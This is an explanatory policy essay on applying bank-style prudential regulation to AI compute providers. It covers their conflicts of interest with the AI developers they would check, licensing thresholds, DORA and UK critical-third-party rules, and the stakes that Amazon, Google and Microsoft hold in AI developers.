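# Prudential Regulation of AI Compute Providers: Independence from Customers and Fair Access to Advanced Chips

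## What is proposed, and why compute providers are singled out

Prudential regulation of AI compute providers is a proposal to supervise companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence roughly as governments supervise banks. These providers include general cloud companies such as Amazon and specialists such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Their customers include AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train AI models. Governments could ask providers to check on these developers, since providers know how much computing power their customers use and can cut off their access. But many providers own shares in the developers they would be checking, earn much of their revenue from them, or compete with them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggested bank-style rules as a remedy, but the idea takes up only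 a few sentences of a long paper, and most of the details are still undecided.

### How developers obtain computing power

Large AI models run on advanced AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips working together in a data centre, which supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. Few companies can afford to build on that scale. The largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, projects that their capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026.

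AI developers mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are exceptions, because their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips.

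Many firms do both. SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Meta owns a very large fleet of chips but still rents more capacity from Google and CoreWeave, while Microsoft rents capacity from smaller clouds and resells it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Such companies typically divide their chips among outside customers, their own AI laboratories and their own products, such as the systems that choose advertisements. Epoch AI could not determine which of these uses takes the most. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell how Google splits scarce chips between Anthropic, a customer, and DeepMind, which it owns.

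### Prudential rules and two kinds of licence

Prudential regulation is continuing supervision of whether a firm is sound, well run and fit for others to rely on. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the central bank, supervises about 1,300 banks, insurers and similar firms. The Bank of England's *What is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)?* explains that the authority fits its scrutiny to each firm and to the damage its collapse would do. The authority also tests how firms would cope with hypothetical crises. The international minimum standard, the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), has 29 principles. Under the fifth, given in Better Regulation's *Principle 5* (2024), a licensing authority must look at a bank's ownership, the fitness of its directors and senior managers, its internal controls and its expected finances, and can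 turn the applicant away even if nobody has done anything wrong.

Conduct rules govern how a firm treats its customers, and in Britain a separate body, the Financial Conduct Authority, oversees them. A bank can be financially sound without treating its customers fairly, and vice versa. Competition law deals with market power in nearly every industry. It forbids price-fixing and the abuse of a dominant position, and it lets authorities block mergers.

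By these definitions, only part of what Heim and colleagues asked for is prudential. A bank supervisor would recognise the demand that providers be fit for their task and independent of their customers. Fair access to chips is closer to conduct rules and competition law, and banking rules offer no ready model for it.

The proposal also conflates two kinds of permission. An operating licence allows a company to run a business, and the authority can attach conditions to it or withdraw it. An export licence allows someone to ship or transfer a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip. An American provider doesn't need an export licence to install Nvidia chips in a Virginia data centre, so a rule that made its chip supply depend on its conduct would need a new legal basis.

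### Four jobs for a provider

The passage on prudential regulation comes late in a broader argument about how to check what AI developers report to governments. Governments had begun to require developers to report on their most powerful models but had few ways to verify those reports. In the United States in 2024, Executive Order 14110 called for reports on any training run above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but any law that relies on developers' own reports has the same gap. Heim and colleagues proposed to fill it by giving compute providers four roles.

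As a *securer*, the provider protects the buildings, hardware and networks that hold a developer's models, to keep the models from being stolen. As a *record keeper*, it retains data, most of which it already collects for billing, on how much computing power each customer used. As a *verifier*, it checks the customer's declarations of who it is, whether a job is training a model or running one, and how many operations the job took (estimating this is called compute accounting). As an *enforcer*, it restricts or withdraws computing power when a customer breaks the rules.

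Suppose the law requires notice before any training run above a certain size, and a developer tells its provider that it is training several small models. The provider compares that statement with the number of chips assigned, the hours they ran and the traffic between machines. If the figures look like one large run, the provider alerts the regulator and may hold back further chips until the developer proves it has given notice.

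Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could already keep the records and close the accounts, and could probably tell large-scale training of models from large-scale use of them. Without seeing a customer's code and data, however, providers could not find out which data the customer had trained on or whether it had run a particular safety test. The checks therefore cover the amount of computing much more than what the customer did with it.

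Governments already require some private firms to screen their customers. Airlines must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and banks must know their customers and watch for laundered money. Regulators would have far fewer compute providers to oversee than banks. In 2023 the newsletter Interconnected compared more than 4,000 American banks with "only a handful of clouds" that mattered for AI. A supplier that rents out chips also keeps some control that it would lose by selling them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) favors this approach over limits on chip purchases partly because a provider can suspend access at any time.

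The spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, has strengthened one objection. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays Alexander's argument that such models make control through cloud providers partly obsolete, because people can run them on machines outside a few large providers. This is a good reason to doubt that providers can police how people use AI. It matters less for training, because building the next leading model still requires an enormous cluster.

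### Why the provider needs supervision too

All of this assumes that a provider will report what it finds. Heim and colleagues doubted that it would if the provider and the developer are the same firm, as at Google, or have close financial ties. Their examples of such ties were Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They wrote that these pairs have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" because both sides gain from rapid progress.

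Owning part of a customer gives a provider an extra reason not to report it. In a hypothetical case, a provider rents chips to a developer for $4 billion a year, owns 10% of it, and notices a training run much larger than the developer declared. If the provider reports the run and the regulator suspends the developer's access for three months, the provider could lose $1 billion in rent. If the news also takes $30 billion off the developer's value, the provider's stake loses $3 billion. When chips are scarce, the provider may recover the rent, since another tenant could move in within days, but that would not make up the loss on its stake. A provider with no stake and a queue of customers would lose almost nothing by reporting the run. In a glut, the rent would matter more, especially to a provider that had built a data centre around one customer.

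Competition, as well as collusion, can compromise a compute provider's reports on its customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and trains its own Gemini models in competition with it. If Google had to flag Anthropic's training runs, it would have a motive to flag too readily, or to study the records to learn about a rival's plans, and a rule designed only to catch leniency would miss both problems.

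Heim and colleagues argue from incentives and do not cite a provider that has covered for a developer. A large cloud company has its own reasons to stay honest, including that banks and government departments also rent from it. A small specialist provider that depends on one customer might be a weaker checker, even if it owns no shares in that customer. Heim and colleagues propose extra outside scrutiny and reporting first, perhaps with a whistleblower scheme, and prudential rules "in the longer term". For developers that run their own data centres, they add direct inspection by the regulator, which seems right because a company cannot be independent of itself.

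### The prudential passage, phrase by phrase

The first sentence of the passage gives the aim: providers should be "fit for acting as regulatory pass-throughs", meaning firms through which a government's rules reach their customers. It includes no test of fitness, but the fifth Basel principle, which covers owners, managers and internal controls, would be a natural place to start. A compute provider would also need records that a supervisor can inspect and staff who can recognise a suspicious workload.

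The proposal also calls for "sufficient independence between compute providers and their customers". Auditing offers a strict standard for comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that individual auditors hold no direct financial stake in the companies they assess and that staff observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditor and client. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that AI companies should pay for their evaluations without choosing the evaluator. A cloud company cannot meet that last condition, because its customers choose it and pay it, sometimes billions of dollars a year. The auditing standard therefore cannot apply in full to compute providers. Someone would have to decide how large a shareholding, what share of revenue and how much common control is too much, or else move the sensitive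 judgements to a body outside the provider.

The rules should also ensure that "advanced AI and compute capabilities are safeguarded". This phrase is the easiest to interpret because the authors discuss security at length elsewhere. They thought that the ordinary protections of 2024, if customers also made an adequate effort, would probably stop opportunistic attackers but not well-resourced and persistent experts. Governments already impose security duties on data centres that handle health and defence data, and an operating licence could do the same for AI.

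The same capabilities must be "accessed in an equitable manner", which can be read in several ways. Equity between rival developers would mean similar terms for similar customers. That calls for a neutrality rule, meaning a duty to serve on reasonable terms and without unjustified discrimination. But a provider could satisfy this rule by offering everyone the same price and still rent only to the richest few. The paper also raises concerns about unequal access to computing power generally, and about rules so costly that smaller firms cannot enter the market. These concerns point towards reserved capacity or subsidies for those who cannot pay, and towards lighter duties for small providers. Equity between countries would be a matter for export policy.

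To enforce the rules, the authors suggest that compliance could be a condition for "maintaining operating licenses or accessing cutting-edge AI chips". Withdrawing a licence would shut down the business and cut off all its customers, including those with nothing to do with AI, so a regulator might never dare to use the power. Refusing new chips would leave the old ones running but gradually put the provider at a disadvantage as competitors move to faster hardware. This sanction could also reach providers abroad, as long as the United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips.

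Microsoft had already proposed licensing AI data centres in May 2023. Under its proposal, AI systems controlling higher-risk critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, would run only in licensed centres. To qualify, an operator would have to build in a second means of human intervention in case the first failed. A provider could meet this engineering requirement even if it owned a large stake in its largest customer.

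It is also unclear who would need to comply. Heim and colleagues deliberately counted large owners that use their chips only in-house as compute providers, so that a developer could not escape regulation by calling its use internal. A licensing law written for companies that rent out chips would miss these owners. When Microsoft takes capacity from a smaller cloud and resells it, either company could be responsible for checking the final customer. The proposal covers only providers capable of supporting the most advanced AI, and it sets no size threshold for licensing. The paper is, in its own words, "not a comprehensive policy blueprint ready for implementation", and it would be unfair to read its three sentences on the proposal as a draft statute.

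### Safety, competition and financial stability

Much of the vagueness comes from treating three different reasons for regulating providers as one. The safety reason, given above, is that governments can rely on providers to detect dangerous or unlawful AI development only if the providers' reports are true. That requires independence, inspection and good security.

The competition reason for regulating compute providers would apply even if AI were harmless. A few companies own equipment that their rivals cannot do without, and *Computational Power and AI* (AI Now Institute, 2023) argues that this concentration gives cloud companies an incentive to protect their dominance. The usual remedies are neutrality rules or, more drastically, structural separation, which bars a company from owning both infrastructure and businesses that depend on it.

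Prudential rules in banking were originally meant to protect financial stability, which has become relevant to computing because the contracts are so large. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that the company's filing for a stock-market listing shows it bound to long cloud contracts, while its own customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put those commitments at roughly $800 billion and the company's funds at $131 billion. Anthropic does not owe the whole sum at once and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. Still, a provider that borrowed to build for such a customer would be in trouble if the customer stopped paying. A bank supervisor would address this risk with exposure limits, which cap how much a firm has at stake with any one customer,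 and with reserves against losses. It is uncertain whether the trouble would spread as a bank failure does, because cloud companies hold no deposits for customers to withdraw, and a buyer could keep a failed company's chips running.

These reasons can support opposite rules. An exposure limit would push a large developer to spread its work over more providers, which would help the providers' finances and probably their independence. But it would also make a single large training run harder to spot, and Heim and colleagues feared that developers would split work among providers to evade detection. They suggested that providers share information to detect such splitting, but warned that sharing customers' details among competitors might raise antitrust problems. DeepMind's position inside Google shows the same conflict. A rich parent company that supplies its own laboratory faces little risk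 of an unpaid bill, but it is a very weak check on that laboratory.

The cost of the rules is a further source of conflict. Interconnected broadly favoured treating cloud providers like banks, but warned in 2023 that the rules would make the biggest providers bigger, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had been pushing the idea. Heim and colleagues conceded the risk. Supervisors may find a few large providers easier to watch, whereas a competition authority would want many smaller ones.

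No government appears to have adopted the whole package. Singapore has come closest to the operating licence. The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), which had its first reading in September, would license cloud companies with average annual revenue of at least S$100 million, for the sake of security and resilience, according to w.media's *Singapore’s Digital Infrastructure Bill introduces licensing requirements* (2026). The United States and Britain have separate parts of the package. The United States controls chips through export licences, which since 19 November 2026 have extended to data centres providing significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). British financial regulators have powers over cloud companies on which many banks depend.

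## Licence conditions for soundness, security and continuity of service

A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, and supervisors monitor it for as long as it holds one. It must keep money in reserve, protect its systems, report serious incidents and plan for its own failure. Financial regulators in the European Union and Britain already oversee the cloud companies on which many banks depend, under rules that cover several of the same duties. A licence for compute providers could borrow from both the bank rules and the cloud rules.

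### Who would need a licence

In Britain, any company that takes deposits as a business needs permission, however small. The same rule for computing would cover a university that rents out a few spare machines, so a law for compute providers would need a threshold. Singapore's bill uses annual revenue, which is easy to verify but a poor guide to AI capacity. A company that hosts ordinary websites could exceed the threshold, while a start-up with a very large new cluster and no paying customers would fall below it.

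A threshold based on chips would track the risk more closely. Suppose, for illustration, that a licence should cover any provider able to host a training run of 10^26 operations within 90 days. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip would complete about 3 × 10^21 operations, so the run would need roughly 32,000 chips. OpenAI had access to more than fifty times as many at the end of 2025. Because each generation of chips is faster, the law would have to set the threshold in operations per second. It would also have to add up the capacity of companies under the same owner.

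The EU and Britain use neither revenue nor capacity. Their authorities select companies by the harm that a failure would do to finance. The EU's rules come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, the common name for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). DORA has four criteria:

- how badly a large-scale failure of the provider would affect financial services, given the number and assets of the firms it serves
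- how important those firms are to the financial system
- how far they rely on the provider for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace the provider.

The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets applied these criteria in 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then assessed the providers together with national supervisors and gave the candidates a chance to respond. On 18 November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, which PwC Legal lists.

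In Britain, the Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, only if disruption of the supplier's services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must consider how much essential activities depend on the services, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. The first four designations, all of cloud companies, took effect on 13 July 2026. The Treasury had found that more than 65% of British organisations rely on these four companies, according to *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five suppliers of financial technology followed on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

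| Main business | EU, November 2025 | Britain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle (July) |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion | none |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange | none |
| IT services and business software | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, SAP, Tata Consultancy Services | none |
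| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 (November) |

Neither list includes CoreWeave or any other specialist AI cloud. A company that rents 100,000 chips to one AI developer and nothing to banks poses little direct threat to the financial system, so the financial authorities have no grounds to designate it. An AI developer might well qualify for designation first, if enough banks came to depend on its models.

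### Owners and managers

In Britain, anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a bank must first get the Prudential Regulation Authority's approval, and regulators must approve the most senior managers before they start work. Applying the same rules to compute providers would let a supervisor block a hostile government from buying a stake, or examine a purchase by an AI developer that rents the provider's chips. The supervisor could also require a named executive to answer personally for the accuracy of reports on customers' training runs.

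The British regime for cloud companies has nothing like this. The authorities designate a company that is already important, so they have no application to refuse. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), a joint statement with the two other financial regulators, requires a designated company to appoint a suitably skilled point of contact and to give notice of significant changes to its board, senior management or group structure. If an AI developer bought a third of a designated cloud company, these rules would entitle the regulators to be notified but would not let them block the purchase.

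### Money in reserve

Six fundamental rules apply to a critical third party in Britain. It must act with integrity, with due skill and care, and prudently. It must also manage risks effectively, keep its affairs under control and deal openly with its regulators. Eight more specific requirements cover:

1. governance
2. risk management
3. suppliers
4. technology and cyber resilience
5. changes to services
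6. a map of the people, equipment and suppliers behind each service
7. incidents
8. the ending of a service.

Almost all of this concerns operations. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators chose not to impose detailed rules on capital, borrowing and liquidity like those for banks. A critical third party should have adequate financial resources and be able to show on request that it is viable, but no rule sets how much money it must hold.

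The international Basel standards require a bank to fund itself with capital, chiefly shareholders' money, equal to at least 8% of its assets after weighting them for risk, so that shareholders bear the first losses when loans go bad. They also require it to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

A compute provider can run out of cash if it loses a large customer. For example, a provider might earn $3 billion a year in rent, pay $1.2 billion to its lenders and spend $600 million on electricity, staff and maintenance. If a customer that accounts for 60% of the rent stops paying, income falls to $1.2 billion against costs of $1.8 billion, and the provider loses $50 million a month. A reserve of $300 million would give it six months to find new tenants. If it then let the empty chips at half the old price, it would earn $2.1 billion a year and survive.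 At a quarter of the old price, it would earn $1.65 billion, lose $150 million a year and eventually fail. The reserve covers a temporary loss of income, but only more funding from shareholders, and so less debt, would protect the provider against a lasting fall in prices.

A lasting fall is more worrying because it is likely to coincide with a large customer's default. A large AI developer would probably stop paying because demand for AI had disappointed or its investors had lost confidence. Other developers would then be cutting back too, and the chips that lenders had accepted as security would be worth much less. A bank supervisor setting the reserve would therefore be wrong to assume that the provider could quickly rent out the chips at the old price. Exposure limits would also address this danger.

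Central banks have begun to study the debt behind AI data centres. In its December 2025 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that losses on this lending could add to financial stability risks if the value of AI companies fell sharply. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the same shift from companies' own cash towards borrowing. This is a good argument for watching the lenders, but a weaker one for imposing capital rules on every provider, since Microsoft and Google could lose a very large tenant and still pay their debts from other businesses. The case for capital rules is strongest for specialist providers that have borrowed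 heavily to serve one or two developers.

### Security and incident reports

Large European banks must let testers imitate real attackers against their live systems at least once every three years. In an equivalent test of a compute provider, testers would try to copy a developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. This theft is harder to remedy than a fraudulent payment, which a bank can often reverse or compensate the victim for, because nobody can recall a stolen model. A licensing authority would therefore have reason to demand proof of good security before the provider took its first large AI customer, and not only at the first annual review.

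The British technology requirement would be a reasonable starting point. It calls for monitoring that can detect unusual activity in close to real time, and for recovery plans that assume initial defences have already failed. It treats industry certificates as only partial evidence, because they may confirm that a control exists without showing that it works. But the requirement covers only services that matter to financial stability, and it does not specify an attacker that a company must be able to withstand, as a licence for AI would have to do.

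Incident reporting rules raise a similar problem of scope. Under DORA, a bank must notify its supervisor of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning about it. Critical third parties in Britain must also report in stages. For them, an incident means a serious disruption to a service on which financial stability depends, or serious harm to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of a financial firm's assets. If an intruder stole an AI developer's model from a cloud company but left the banks' data alone, the theft would meet neither definition. The company might still have to tell the regulators, but only under a general duty to disclose anything that could badly damage its reputation.

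A licence for compute providers would need its own list of reportable incidents. Model theft and an intruder's use of a customer's chips are the obvious entries. The list should also include the loss of usage records, because without them a provider can no longer check what its customers declare.

### Keeping customers' work running after a failure

In March 2023 the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank was about to collapse. The Bank of England sold it to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and customers could use their accounts on Monday. Such rescues work because authorities have the legal power to transfer a failing bank and large banks must plan for their own failure.

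When 2e2, a British IT company, failed in 2013, its administrators asked data-centre customers for nearly £1 million to keep the machines on. The eighth British requirement is meant to prevent this. A critical third party must have arrangements to end each service in an orderly way or transfer it to someone else, and to return customers' data in an accessible format. The Bank of England expects the company to prepare these arrangements during normal business. The duty continues in insolvency, although a court-appointed administrator can ask the regulators to waive it.

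When a compute provider fails, the practical solution is usually to keep its site running under new management, because AI developers cannot easily move. A developer can copy its data and the saved state of a half-trained model elsewhere, but it needs tens of thousands of connected chips to continue training, and few rivals have that many idle. If the failed provider used Google's TPUs and the replacement offers Nvidia chips, the developer must also adapt its software. Britain took this approach when Bulb, an energy supplier with about 1.5 million customers, failed in 2021. Administrators kept it trading with government money until Octopus Energy took it over the following year.

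An orderly-failure plan for a compute provider would thus mostly concern how to pay its bills. The imaginary provider above needs $150 million to cover 90 days of electricity, staff and maintenance, or $450 million if it must also pay its lenders. The lower figure is enough only if the lenders agree in advance to wait for payment. They may refuse, or charge more for the loan, because the chips securing it lose value every month. A lender might do best to seize the chips and sell them, which is what the customers need to avoid.

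Insolvency also creates a safety problem, because an administrator normally works for the creditors and has a strong incentive to rent the chips to whoever pays most. If the provider had been checking its customers' training runs for the government, the plan would have to specify who continues the checks and set aside money for the staff.

### Supervision and withdrawal

In Britain, a company designated as a critical third party must assess its own compliance within three months and then every year. It must test whether it could keep disruption to each important service within a tolerable level in severe but plausible conditions, and rehearse with some of its customers how it would respond to an incident. The Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) states that "self-assessment does not mean self-regulation". Regulators can follow up by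 examining a company in detail or commissioning a report from an outside expert, and they warn companies against an excessive "good news culture" in their self-assessments.

The regulators received 62 responses to their draft rules, according to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024). Technology suppliers asked them to rely as much as possible on existing certificates and internal tests, whereas financial firms wanted the suppliers to share more information and be more accountable. A consultation on compute providers would probably divide providers and AI developers in the same way, though developers might side with the providers on checks on the developers themselves.

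The European overseers have stronger powers to investigate a provider than to make it change. They can demand documents and inspect premises. If a provider refuses, they can impose a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of $365 billion, that would be up to $10 million a day, or about $1.8 billion in all. But they can only recommend how to fix a problem, and a provider may decline and explain why. The overseers can then make the refusal public, and as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

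British regulators can go further under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which allows them to make binding rules for critical third parties and to direct one to do, or stop doing, anything they specify, if this advances their objectives. The company can challenge a direction before a tribunal. If it breaks the rules, the regulators can criticise it publicly, attach conditions to its services or ban it from supplying financial firms. The Act's chapter on critical third parties gives them no power to fine.

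The ban is of limited use. The Treasury designates a company because losing its services could threaten financial stability, yet the regulators may impose a ban only if they are satisfied that doing so will not threaten financial stability. It is difficult to see how a ban could meet that condition when thousands of firms use the service every day and cannot quickly replace it. A narrower ban, such as one on new contracts, could meet it.

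An authority that licensed compute providers would face the same difficulty if its only sanction were to revoke the licence. It would need intermediate steps that keep existing customers' work running. It could stop the provider from taking new AI customers or opening new sites, require it to replace the responsible managers, or put an administrator in charge until a buyer appeared. It would then revoke the licence last, after the customers had moved.

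### What three outages reveal about dependence

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services in Northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. The fault was in the software that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases. Those affected included customers of Lloyds Bank and users of the British tax authority's website. Nine days later a faulty configuration change at Microsoft took down Azure Front Door, which directs traffic to many companies' websites. The outage affected Alaska Airlines and Heathrow Airport, and recovery took more than eight hours.

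Microsoft's next major outage lasted longer. Reports of problems with Outlook and other office services began on the morning of 12 November 2026, US time, and the website Downdetector received more than 97,000 complaints about Outlook in the United States alone, according to Pala (2026), in *Microsoft outage nears 12-hour mark, with no clear timeline for full recovery*. Some servers had unexpectedly become unavailable, which overloaded the rest, and Microsoft's first repairs did not work. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026) traced the failure to a routine capacity upgrade and reported disruption to businesses, hospitals, courts and airlines in at least 74 countries. Microsoft declared an internal "Code Red", according to Hale (2026), in *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage*.

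All three failures began in the companies' own systems, and two began with changes the company had made. More capital would not have prevented them. The fifth British requirement comes much closer to addressing the cause, because it requires a company to assess, test and approve each change in advance and to plan what to do if it goes wrong.

Oversight did not prevent the November outage either. European authorities had designated Microsoft almost a year before the outage, and British authorities four months before. But the British regime had barely started. Microsoft's first self-assessment was due only in October, and it has until July 2027 to finish mapping its services and write its incident plan. The European record is more discouraging, but one outage is not enough to tell how many others the overseers helped to avoid.

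The outages are strong evidence that hospitals, airlines and banks depend on a few cloud companies. They are weaker evidence about AI training, because a developer that loses its cluster for a day can usually resume from the last saved version of the model, losing a day's rent and some time. A hospital that uses a finished model to read scans can't wait that long. A licence could therefore set strict limits on downtime for chips that run models for critical customers, and looser limits for chips that train models.

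### What the financial regimes leave out

The British regulators oversee only the important services that a company supplies to finance, not its wider operations, according to the Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). This scope excludes nearly everything Heim and colleagues wanted supervision to cover. A designated cloud company can own a large part of an AI developer, earn most of its AI revenue from that developer and refuse chips to the developer's rivals without breaching the fundamental rules or the eight requirements.

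Even the rule on integrity applies only to those important financial services. If a cloud company lied to an AI safety agency about the size of a customer's training run, it might break some other law, but the financial regulators could not treat the lie as a breach of the integrity rule unless it also affected those services. They couldn't make a new rule to cover such a lie, because Parliament lets them make rules for critical third parties only in connection with services to financial firms, and only to advance their own objectives, such as financial stability. DORA similarly aims to make financial firms resilient, and it does not require a provider to be independent of AI developers or to allocate its chips fairly.

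Still, under the two regimes, the largest cloud companies have accepted continuing supervision by public authorities, with inspections and compulsory tests, as a condition of serving an important industry. A government that wanted to supervise them in the role of checking AI developers would need a new legal purpose and a different list of companies, but could copy much of the regimes' supervisory powers and procedures.

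### Whether licensing would protect the largest providers

One objection to such rules is that their fixed costs favour the biggest providers. If compliance cost every provider $20 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $100 billion and 10% for one with sales of $200 million. The small provider would have to raise its prices or leave the market. A licence could also become a mark of quality that large customers insist on. British regulators evidently saw this danger, since they state in *PS16/24* that a designated supplier is not inherently more resilient than a rival without the designation.

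Very few new banks opened in the United States after the financial crisis. Adams and Gramlich, two economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016) that low interest rates and weak demand explained at least three-quarters of the decline. That leaves a real but smaller effect for the stricter rules introduced after the crisis, which many people blamed. In AI computing, too, the price of chips and electricity probably keeps out far more companies than a licence would.

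Duties can also rise with size. The EU and British regimes do this crudely, by covering only companies whose failure would matter to the whole financial system, which leaves out small competitors. British regulators also adjust their demands to the number and importance of a company's services. A new British bank can open with restrictions, usually including a £50,000 cap on its total deposits, and spend up to a year building its systems before it gets full permission. A new compute provider could likewise start with a limited number of chips. This would help it less than it helps a bank, because a compute provider must order its chips and electricity long before it opens, and its lenders will want to know that full permission is coming.

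Lighter rules for smaller firms also carry risk. In 2018 the United States raised the threshold for automatically applying its strictest bank rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and failed a few months later. In its own review, the Federal Reserve attributed the failure partly to the lighter treatment.

Scaling duties to a provider's size works for some duties but not for security. Capital requirements and failure plans can reasonably grow with the number of customers who would suffer and the amount of debt at stake. Security requirements can't, because a small provider that hosts one leading model holds something as valuable to a thief as anything at Amazon. If the small provider must match Amazon's protection, it bears the full fixed costs of doing so, and scaling the other duties only partly answers the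 objection about fixed costs. A government would have to subsidise small providers' security or accept that the most advanced work will stay with a few large companies.

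## How compute providers and AI developers depend on each other

The compute providers most able to pay for strong security also have the closest ties to their customers. Amazon and Google each own about a seventh of Anthropic, Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and all three train their own AI models. The developers depend on the providers for chips, money and many of their sales.

Developers have few large suppliers to choose from. The market analyst Synergy Research Group estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, Amazon took about 28% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority put Amazon and Microsoft at 30% to 40% each. These figures include websites and ordinary storage as well as AI, so they are only a rough guide to the market for AI chips, where Oracle and CoreWeave matter more than in the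 cloud market as a whole.

The table lists the main pairings. A backlog is the value of signed contracts for services that the provider has not yet delivered. The figures for Oracle and CoreWeave are older than most of the others.

| Provider and customer | Provider's stake in the customer | What the customer has agreed to buy | Weight in the provider's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | about 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services, agreed in October 2025 | about 11% of revenue, July to September 2026 |
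| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7%, projected in November 2026 | at least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | about 19% of the cloud backlog |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.7%, projected in November 2026 | at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | at least $16.5 billion a year on average |
| Oracle and OpenAI | no large stake known | about $300 billion over five years, as reported in September 2025 | possibly more than half of the backlog of November 2025 |
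| CoreWeave and Microsoft | no large stake known | several multi-year contracts | 62% of revenue in 2024 |

### Shares without votes

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 put a price on the largest of these stakes. Its shares sold at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Anthropic's filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). At the offer price, Amazon's stake would be worth roughly $220 billion and Google's about $205 billion. Amazon had invested $18 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026).

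Stakes of this size can matter more to a provider than the rent it collects. If Anthropic's value fell by 5%, Amazon would lose about $11 billion on paper, as much as Anthropic's minimum purchases bring it in an average year. Amazon also has to pay for chips and electricity out of that revenue. Changes in Anthropic's value already affect Amazon's accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its holding in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from a new funding round that raised the value of its shares.

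Amazon's and Google's shares give them almost no power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N stock, which is held mainly by "strategic business partners" and has no votes except where the law requires them. A company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board. So neither Amazon nor Google can order Anthropic to do anything as a shareholder. But removing the votes doesn't make a provider a more honest checker, because Class N shares earn the same as ordinary shares and a provider that reported a violation would lose just as much money as if its shares had votes.

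Google's latest purchase has a similar limitation. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion more of Class N stock as part of the listing. If the purchase took Google over an ownership threshold in the contract, the excess would become a loan note, so Google would own fewer shares but have the same amount of money in Anthropic.

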